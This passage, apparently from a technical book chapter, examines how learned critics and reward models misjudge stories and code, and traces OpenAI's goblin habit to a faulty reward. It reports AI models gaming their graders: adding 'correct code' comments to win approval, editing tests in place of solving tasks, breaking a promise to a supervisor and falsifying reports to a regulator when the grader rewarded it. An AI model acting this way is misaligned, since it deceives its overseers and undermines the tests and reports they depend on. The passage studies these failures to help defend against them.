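Asking a general-purpose model does little to settle such a dispute. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) reports that the publisher of *Granta*, whose website carried the Commonwealth winner, asked Claude whether AI had written the story. Claude answered that a person had almost certainly not written it unaided, but that some passages were specific in a way that models struggle to produce unprompted.

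### What a label does to a rating

Another human weakness is easier to compare, because people and models have taken the same test. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from the same basic story. For each pair, 556 people and 13 language models chose the passage that better matched the intended style.

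One group saw no information about authorship, another saw correct labels, and a third saw reversed labels that credited GPT-4's passage to Queneau. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between reversed and correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

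Without labels, the models showed no preference and the human readers slightly favoured GPT-4's prose. Adding labels shifted both groups towards whichever passage was labelled as human, and the shift was two and a half times as large for the models.

The gap can also be expressed on the scale of a Bradley–Terry critic's scores. Reversing the labels without changing the text multiplied the odds that a person would choose GPT-4's passage by 1.75, equivalent to raising that passage's score by 0.56 relative to its rival's. For the models, the odds rose by a factor of 4.21, or 1.44 on the same scale. When two stories' scores differ by 1.44, the higher-scoring one wins about 81% of the time.

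All 13 models showed the bias. It was smallest in Llama 4 Maverick, though still larger than the average among people, and largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Queneau's fame doesn't explain the bias, because it persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the AI was described as "an award-winning AI". In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the bias averaged 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin also found that evaluators reversed their criteria to fit the label, praising a feature in a passage labelled human and criticising the same feature in one labelled AI.

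They suggest that the models learned a human prejudice during training and amplified it. That supports Shevlin's view that people and models share some weaknesses, but it also shows that a shared weakness can be much stronger in the model. Sears and Weisberg's readers had the same prejudice. They rated stories higher when the label said a human wrote them, though the label was wrong half the time.

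The bias may not matter much when a critic compares several unlabelled stories by the same generator, but it could matter if a story can include its own label. A writer trained on such a judge might learn to add a note about the author's childhood or a dedication to a late grandmother, and the judge might score the story higher. No experiment here has tested this, but removing such notes before scoring would be an easy precaution.

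The choice of judges also affects how easily anyone can correct their errors. If a judge's rating has a constant bias $b$ and a random error with standard deviation $s$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ independent ratings is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $b=0.5$ and $s=1$, a single rating has an expected squared error of 1.25, and the average of 100 ratings has one of 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from the bias. Asking the same model 100 times therefore removes almost all of the noise but none of the bias toward nonsense. People on a panel share biases too, as the labels showed, but they also disagree for individual reasons, and some of those differences cancel out when their ratings are averaged.

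Shevlin gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions with little human oversight, which he considers open to exploitation. An author who finds wording that raises a model's rating can use it at every journal that relies on that model.

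## Learned judges of code

Researchers can run a program to see whether it works, so a code judge's errors are easier to measure than a story judge's. They can also change how a program looks without changing what it does. If the judge's verdict on whether the program is correct then changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

### What tests leave out

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers turn real bug fixes into a reward. They take a change already merged into a project, separate the fix from the tests that came with it, and return the project to its state before the fix. The generator then attempts a repair and earns the reward only if the tests pass.

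Tests that cover too few cases pass wrong programs, and others fail correct ones, for example by requiring a particular error message. A generator with internet access can also look up the original fix and copy it. Despite these flaws, tests are a much better gold score than anything available for stories.

Tests also don't measure everything developers care about. A function can pass every test with variables named `a1` to `a40`, and a web page can have working buttons but unreadable grey text on a grey background. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists readability and idiomatic style among the qualities that models learn from human preferences. Tests can miss design problems too, such as a function in the wrong file. A critic that scores a web page's appearance has to look at the rendered page, so it probably has the same weaknesses as other image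 critics.

Ordinary software can check some aspects of code quality. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a reward from a static checker, which analyzes a program without running it and finds unused variables, unreachable code and signs of excessive complexity. The checker can't determine whether a variable's name describes what the variable holds.

Learned critics are often weak at judging the qualities of code that tests don't check. *Themis* (2026) found that existing code reward models were often no better than random at judging efficiency and security. Most also did worse on code from real projects than on code from programming contests. Training on comparisons that cover several qualities helped a lot, and the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat several general-purpose reward models more than 100 times its size.

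### The same program with a different surface

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how well six LLM judges could tell whether programs were correct. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by a human. They removed the original comments and altered each program in six ways that don't affect its behaviour.

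The simplest change was a comment at the top reading "correct code". The table shows how often four of the judges approved the Python programs.

| Judge | Right programs, original | Right programs, with comment | Wrong programs, original | Wrong programs, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
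| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The comment made every judge more lenient towards both right and wrong programs. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy might miss this. Averaged over the two kinds of program, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for GPT-4o and rose by 4.5 points for Llama, which had been rejecting half of the right programs and so benefited from leniency. A generator trained on these verdicts would learn to put the comment on every program, because it raises the chance of approval whether or not the program works.

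The other five alterations had smaller effects or lowered the verdicts. The table gives the average size of the change in accuracy, in either direction, across all judges and languages.

| Alteration | Average change in accuracy | Usual effect on approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that describe the wrong task | 15.3 points | Fewer |
| Comment that the author is a beginner | 5.6 points | Fewer |
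| Random 24-letter variable names | 4.3 points | More |
| One long function that the program never uses | 3.1 points | No clear pattern |

Comments suggesting that an expert wrote the code had a weak effect, mostly positive for GPT-4o, its smaller version and Gemini. GPT-4o approved 86.5% of the correct Java programs, but 59.8% when their comments described a different task. Llama 3.1 70B's approval rate on the same programs fell from 54.8% to 25.1%. The judges had to decide whether each program did what the problem asked, and a false comment doesn't change that, although a human reviewer should object to it.

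Programming language made almost no difference, with average changes ranging from 7.4 points for C++ to 8.0 for Python. Larger judges weren't reliably more robust. Under the false task descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by 20.8 points and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1.

Moon and colleagues then varied the size of two alterations to the Python programs, with Gemini as the judge. Random two-letter variable names raised approvals, and longer names raised them further, although a person would find such code harder to read. Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long and raised approvals of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length, which story critics also reward.

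Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict cut the average effect of the alterations on wrong programs from 8.4 points to 4.1, and slightly reduced the effect on correct ones. But its accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

These judges are now old, and beginner contest problems are short. Newer judges may do better. A program's surface may matter so much to a judge that can't run the code because the judge can't always work out what the code does, and then has to rely partly on how it looks. In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (2025), models failed in 41% of cases to recognise that a program and a rewritten version of it were equivalent, or in about 29% with some simple added context. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that models were almost always right about two identical programs but did much worse after simple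 edits.

Trained reward models also react to surface features of code. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) added comments to solutions to 353 small Python problems and scored them with a small public reward model. The score rose by 0.083 on working code and by 0.154 on buggy code. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.154 means about 54% of people would choose the commented version. Reinforcement learning favours even an advantage this small if it is consistent.

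After a statistical correction removed the part of the score linked to formatting, there was no clear effect in either case. Comments may still be relevant to quality, and a critic of readability should reward good ones. But when a critic returns a single number, tidy comments can offset a bug, much as an image's looks offset unrequested content in HPSv3's scores.

### Cues in the prompt and judges that are too strict

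The text around the code can also change a judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the programs the same and added one cue at a time to the judge's instructions, such as a claim of authority or a remark about length. The judge had to pick the better of two candidates, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose when the cue favoured the better candidate and fell sharply when it favoured the worse one. An irrelevant distraction lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%, removing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

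Judges also reject code that works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 700 tasks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, and the models often rejected the correct one. They did so more often when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix, perhaps because the request suggests that there is something to fix. To catch these errors, Jin and Chen run the original program and the proposed fix through the same tests, which can show whether the fix was needed.

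*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge it tested underrated the correctness of human-written code. The judges sometimes misread a statement, objected to standard library functions because their definitions weren't in view, or marked the code down for something other than correctness.

### Approvals that rise without better code

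A judge can be both too strict and easy to fool, and training a generator against it makes the second fault worse. In an invented example, a judge rejects 10% of a generator's correct patches, which are small changes meant to fix a bug, and approves 20% of its wrong ones. Training then teaches the generator to make its wrong patches look right, so the judge approves 80% of them.

| | Right patches approved | Wrong patches approved | Total approved | Share of approved patches that are wrong |
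|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69 | 9% |
| After training | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 | 28% |

Approvals rise from 69 to 87 out of 100 patches, but the generator still writes 70 right patches. A developer who assumed that the judge still approved 90% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones would solve $0.9r + 0.2(100-r) = 87$ for the number of right patches $r$ and conclude that it had risen from 70 to about 96. The judge hasn't changed, so testing it again on the old patches would give the same error rates.

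Testing a sample of approved patches would reveal the problem. If the tests caught every wrong patch, about two out of 20 would fail before training and five or six after it. Developers can also require each patch to pass both the tests and the judge, as in VARL, which fixed bugs accurately while keeping its edits small. If every correct patch and a tenth of the wrong ones pass the tests, about 65 patches are accepted after training, and fewer than 4% of those are wrong. This assumes that wrong patches the judge approves are no more likely to pass the tests than other wrong patches.

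Real critics can make selection worse even before any training, as Starling-7B did in Gui and colleagues' tests.

### Critics trained to find bugs

A critic can also point out specific faults, which a person or a test can then check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to do this. It reads a question and a program that answers it, then quotes passages from the program and explains what is wrong with each.

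Most of its training data came from ChatGPT-written code that contractors had edited to insert subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it during a review. They checked that an existing LLM critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The researchers also trained discriminators to tell the edited code from untouched code, and small ones struggled, which suggests that the bugs weren't obvious.

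The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the sabotaged program, including one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. Because the contractor knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded convincing. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained on its scores. Versions of CriticGPT trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

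Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, the paper's abstract reports a 63% preference over human critiques. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, gives 63% as the preference over ChatGPT's critiques, so it isn't clear which comparison the figure describes. The human critics were paid contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers could probably beat the models.

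Critiques with more comments caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Suppose a critique with three comments scores 2.0, one with six comments scores 1.7, and each comment adds $\lambda$ to the score. With $\lambda=0.05$ the shorter critique ranks higher, 2.15 to 2.0, and with $\lambda=0.2$ the longer one does, 2.9 to 2.6. Raising $\lambda$ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

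McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better critiques lead to better generators. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, and they warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own. The programs were short, and reviewing them didn't require looking through a whole project.

OpenAI has since built a reviewer for real projects, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. This reviewer can search the whole project and run code, and both abilities helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. The team deliberately gave up some bugs to avoid annoying programmers. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

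$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose an uncaught bug takes up 60 minutes of someone's time, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance wastes a minute on average. A comment about a typo that would take up 2 minutes of someone's time isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

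Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for human-written changes. When the reviewer had less time to think, its accuracy also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they could easily share blind spots. Programmers may also act on mistaken comments, and these figures don't count the bugs that the reviewer misses.

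Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one critic for both training and review. False alarms do little harm in training because the generator can write more patches. If the judge in the earlier example approved 70% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, it would approve about 50 patches, and 3% of those would be wrong. A programmer would soon ignore such a strict reviewer. Strictness can still harm training, because the generator may learn to write overcautious or stylised code to avoid complaints.

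### Measuring whether a model writes for its grader

A generator can discover a judge's weakness by trial and error, or it can form a belief about what the judge rewards and write accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a way to measure the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking.

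When the grader and the user want the same thing, a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the user, so the researchers gave the two different preferences. They further trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described which coding style each party preferred but never showed a model following those preferences, because the copies could have simply imitated it.

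The researchers used invented documents because models may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader's criteria conflicted with the user's preference and wrote in the user's preferred style, apparently because it suspected it was being tested on this.

The researchers used four authorities: an automated OpenAI grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law, which served as a control. They set these against each other in pairs, over three choices of style that make no difference to correctness, such as single or double quotation marks. For the grader $G$, a rival authority $D$ and a style $f$, the measure is

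$$\text{gap} = R(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ wants the opposite}) - R(G \text{ wants the opposite},\ D \text{ wants } f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$. Suppose one copy learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and it uses double marks in 80% of its programs. The other copy learns the reverse and uses them in 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

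Using two authorities matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks might assume that users like them too. In early experiments with a single authority, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model was serving the grader or users.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the grader's gap over each of the other three authorities grew during training, while the gaps among those three changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

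Another test looked at honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
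|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually broke its promise before it read any documents. Believing the grader rewarded finishing barely changed that rate. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

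Training that rewarded cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

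To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training rather than to the measurement.

The method took a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the documents hadn't worked. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The versions studied had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently.

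If the tendency is general, a reward-seeking generator that has read about judges favouring "correct code" comments could add one on its first attempt. Some generators in the experiments with planted flaws, by contrast, apparently never discovered the feature that earned extra reward.

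## The reward signal behind ChatGPT's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 29 April, explains how OpenAI's models picked up a habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In most of the cases so far, researchers trained against a critic to see what would go wrong, but this habit appeared in a product that millions of people were using. OpenAI found the faulty reward only by working backwards from its effects.

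### A word that multiplied

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

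A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4. Users collected lines such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", which Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted. OpenAI looked again and found that the habit was concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing a personality adds instructions to the conversation, and those for "Nerdy" described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore

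$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high. OpenAI reasoned that a word in fashion across the internet would have spread more evenly. The ratio doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of training, though, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also bring up goblins more often themselves.

### Finding the reward

OpenAI suspected its training because the habit had grown from one release to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task keeps the topic from skewing the result, since tasks about fantasy games might produce both more goblins and higher scores. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the data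 sets.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets or the size of the advantage. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 data sets, with 16 of the 21 favouring creatures. In that case, a reward with no preference would favour creatures in 16 or more data sets about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this calculation somewhat understates its likelihood because OpenAI singled out this reward for standing out from the others.

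The comparison also can't show that the reward responded to the words themselves. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Scoring the same reply twice, once with "goblin" and once with "problem", would show whether the word itself changes the score. The difference hardly matters for the model being trained, because training also reinforces whatever accompanies a high score, as it did with the flaws Wang and colleagues planted.

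A slight preference for goblins could have been enough to produce the habit. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's charts that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or about 40-fold. Under the formula for the best generator with a KL penalty, a score advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies a rare habit by about $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, an advantage of 0.37 would produce the whole rise. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that advantage means 59% of people would choose the goblin version. The value of $\beta$ is invented and the two models differ in many other ways, so this calculation only illustrates how small a bias could produce such a rise.

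It isn't clear what kind of critic produced the scores. Mother Jones describes rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention human evaluators. A reward model or an LLM judge seems more likely for a trait like nerdiness.

### How the habit left its personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1 to 10 per 100 replies with the Nerdy instructions and from 1 to 10 per 7,800 replies without them, both rates would have risen tenfold, but hardly anyone using ChatGPT without those instructions would notice.

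Growth in the released models was much less even. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 737% in the Quirky personality, 265% in Friendly and 64% in Default, and fell in Efficient and Professional. The increase seems to have been larger in more playful personalities. OpenAI doesn't explain why these results differ from the training measurements. The other personalities' instructions may have encouraged or suppressed goblins, and public conversations also differ from training samples.

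The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Developers take some of those examples from earlier models' outputs. If they contain goblins, the next model learns to copy them even if no reward favours goblins any more. OpenAI describes this as a five-step loop, and it has much better evidence for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
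|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | Shown. OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| 2. Some rewarded outputs contain the tic | Shown by the audit |
| 3. The tic becomes more common in the model's outputs | Shown by tracking mentions. OpenAI inferred that the reward caused the rise |
| 4. Those outputs become fine-tuning examples | Partly shown. Many of GPT-5.5's examples contained the words, but OpenAI doesn't say how many came from rewarded outputs |
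| 5. The model produces the tic more readily | Inferred |

The best support for the last step is that GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly as well as through the data. OpenAI does not report training a copy without the contaminated examples, which would have shown how much they mattered.

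A simple model of the loop shows why removing the reward isn't enough. Let $r$ be a model's rate of goblins after fine-tuning and $h$ the ordinary rate in human text. Reward training multiplies $r$ by $g$, and a share $s$ of the next model's examples comes from the result:

$$r_{\text{next}} = s\,g\,r + (1-s)\,h$$

With $s=0.5$, $g=4$ and an ordinary rate of 1 per 10,000 replies, the rate rises from 1 to 2.5, 5.5 and 11.5 over three generations. If the developers then remove the reward ($g=1$) but go on reusing outputs, it falls to 6.3, 3.6 and 2.3 over the next three, still more than twice the ordinary rate. Filtering the examples brings the rate down faster.

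### Goblins in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on replies that all mentioned goblins. Each run used a single system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation). They then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the habit of mentioning goblins was mostly limited to that prompt. Goblins were 62 percentage points more common under it than under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of its replies under the training prompt and 39% under the others, and Llama in 60% and 51%.

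Earlier training mattered even more. Training the model on goblins under a specific prompt gave goblin rates of 64% under that prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. When the model was first trained on goblins with no system prompt, the rate elsewhere reached 46%, and the same specific-prompt training then raised it to 68%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model under every prompt, so training in a setting close to the default changes the model's behaviour in general.

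If ChatGPT works in a similar way, the effect of the Nerdy reward alone might have stayed fairly contained, and much of the spread would have come from reusing outputs in general fine-tuning. But these models learned by imitating replies that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward, and reinforcement learning may spread habits more readily. In another of the group's experiments, Qwen learned under a programmer's prompt to cheat on coding tasks by supplying its own test function. It cheated 50% of the time under that prompt and between 42% and 55% of the time under three others.

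### Four remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along for these changes to help, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows creatures only when they are clearly relevant. The list comes from a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which turned up several overused creatures. It omits frogs because most mentions of them were legitimate.

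Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the Nerdy personality was removed, but this could have happened without any change to the model's weights. If Nerdy's users moved to the other personalities and got goblins at the usual rate there, total mentions would fall by about two thirds. Mentions then rose further in GPT-5.5.

An instruction may be a weak fix. In the cheating experiment, Qwen cheated 54% of the time even under a prompt that told it not to resort to reward hacking. On 5 May 2026, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* listed eight goblin phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, including "the little goblin gearbox inside the velvet box". This was one person's experience, and the conversation was in ChatGPT, so the Codex instruction may not have applied. Nobody seems to have published figures since then on how often the models mention goblins,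 so we don't know whether the habit disappeared from models trained after the repair.

### How good the evidence is

The habit is well documented. Users quoted examples of it, and the instruction against it was in code that OpenAI had made public. The cause is harder to verify because only OpenAI has the training data and the rewards. Bogdanovici's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists the missing information, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and the separate contributions of the prompt, the reward and the reused data.

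Without absolute rates, a rise of 175% could mean going from 4 goblins to 11 in every million replies or in every hundred. The ratio of 78 does give a rough upper limit on the rate outside Nerdy. Even if Nerdy replies had averaged one goblin each, which is surely too many, the other replies would have averaged one for every 78 replies.

That also explains how an outside test could miss it. The LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes asking several GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post counts the results as evidence against a training reward as the cause, but at a rate of one goblin in 78 replies, a set of ten would contain none 88% of the time. Most of the other questions asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor.

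OpenAI's explanation is still the most plausible one available. The concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality, the bias of the Nerdy reward and the contaminated data all support it, and it doesn't flatter the company. How much each part contributed is unknown.

### A habit with no word to search for

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post, points out that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun. It suggests that most side effects of a reward would be harder to see, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools, how confident it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question. The post's claim that these hidden side effects are probably much more common than visible ones is a reasonable guess.

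Each stage of OpenAI's investigation relied on searching for a word. A habit such as agreeing too readily with the user would be harder to measure, because counting it would take a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of overly agreeable replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the true rate rose from 1% to 2.75%, the same 175% increase as for "goblin", the measured rate would rise from 5.8% to 7.1%, an increase of only 23%. If developers used this classifier to filter the training data, more than two thirds of the replies it flagged would not be overly agreeable, and it would miss a fifth of those that were. Developers might not think to build a classifier at all for habits of plot, like the repeated story arcs that ordinary diversity measures miss.

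The goblin inquiry began after users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI's post explains why ChatGPT mentioned the creatures but does not return to the overfamiliarity.

Habits that are harder to count may also spread further beyond the prompt used in training. After training with the nerdy prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of goblin mentions was 62 points higher under that prompt than elsewhere. The gap was only 26 points for telling users that their wrong answers were right and 19 for cheating on coding tests. This may be partly because an untrained model already agrees with some wrong answers but almost never mentions goblins. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others.

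One remedy doesn't require anyone to know what the habit is. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under one prompt while penalising any change in how it replied without a system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}})\,\|\,f_0(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s_{\text{train}})$ is the usual training loss under the training prompt, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $f_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, $s_{\text{default}}$ means no added system prompt, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty cut cheating on the coding tasks to 0.2% or less under every prompt, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but removed most of those gains.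 In the goblin experiment, a similar penalty cut Qwen's rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% without reducing it under the training prompt.

The penalty preserves the frozen copy's existing habits. If that copy had learned to mention goblins from reused examples, as OpenAI believes GPT-5.5 did, the penalty would have preserved that habit too.
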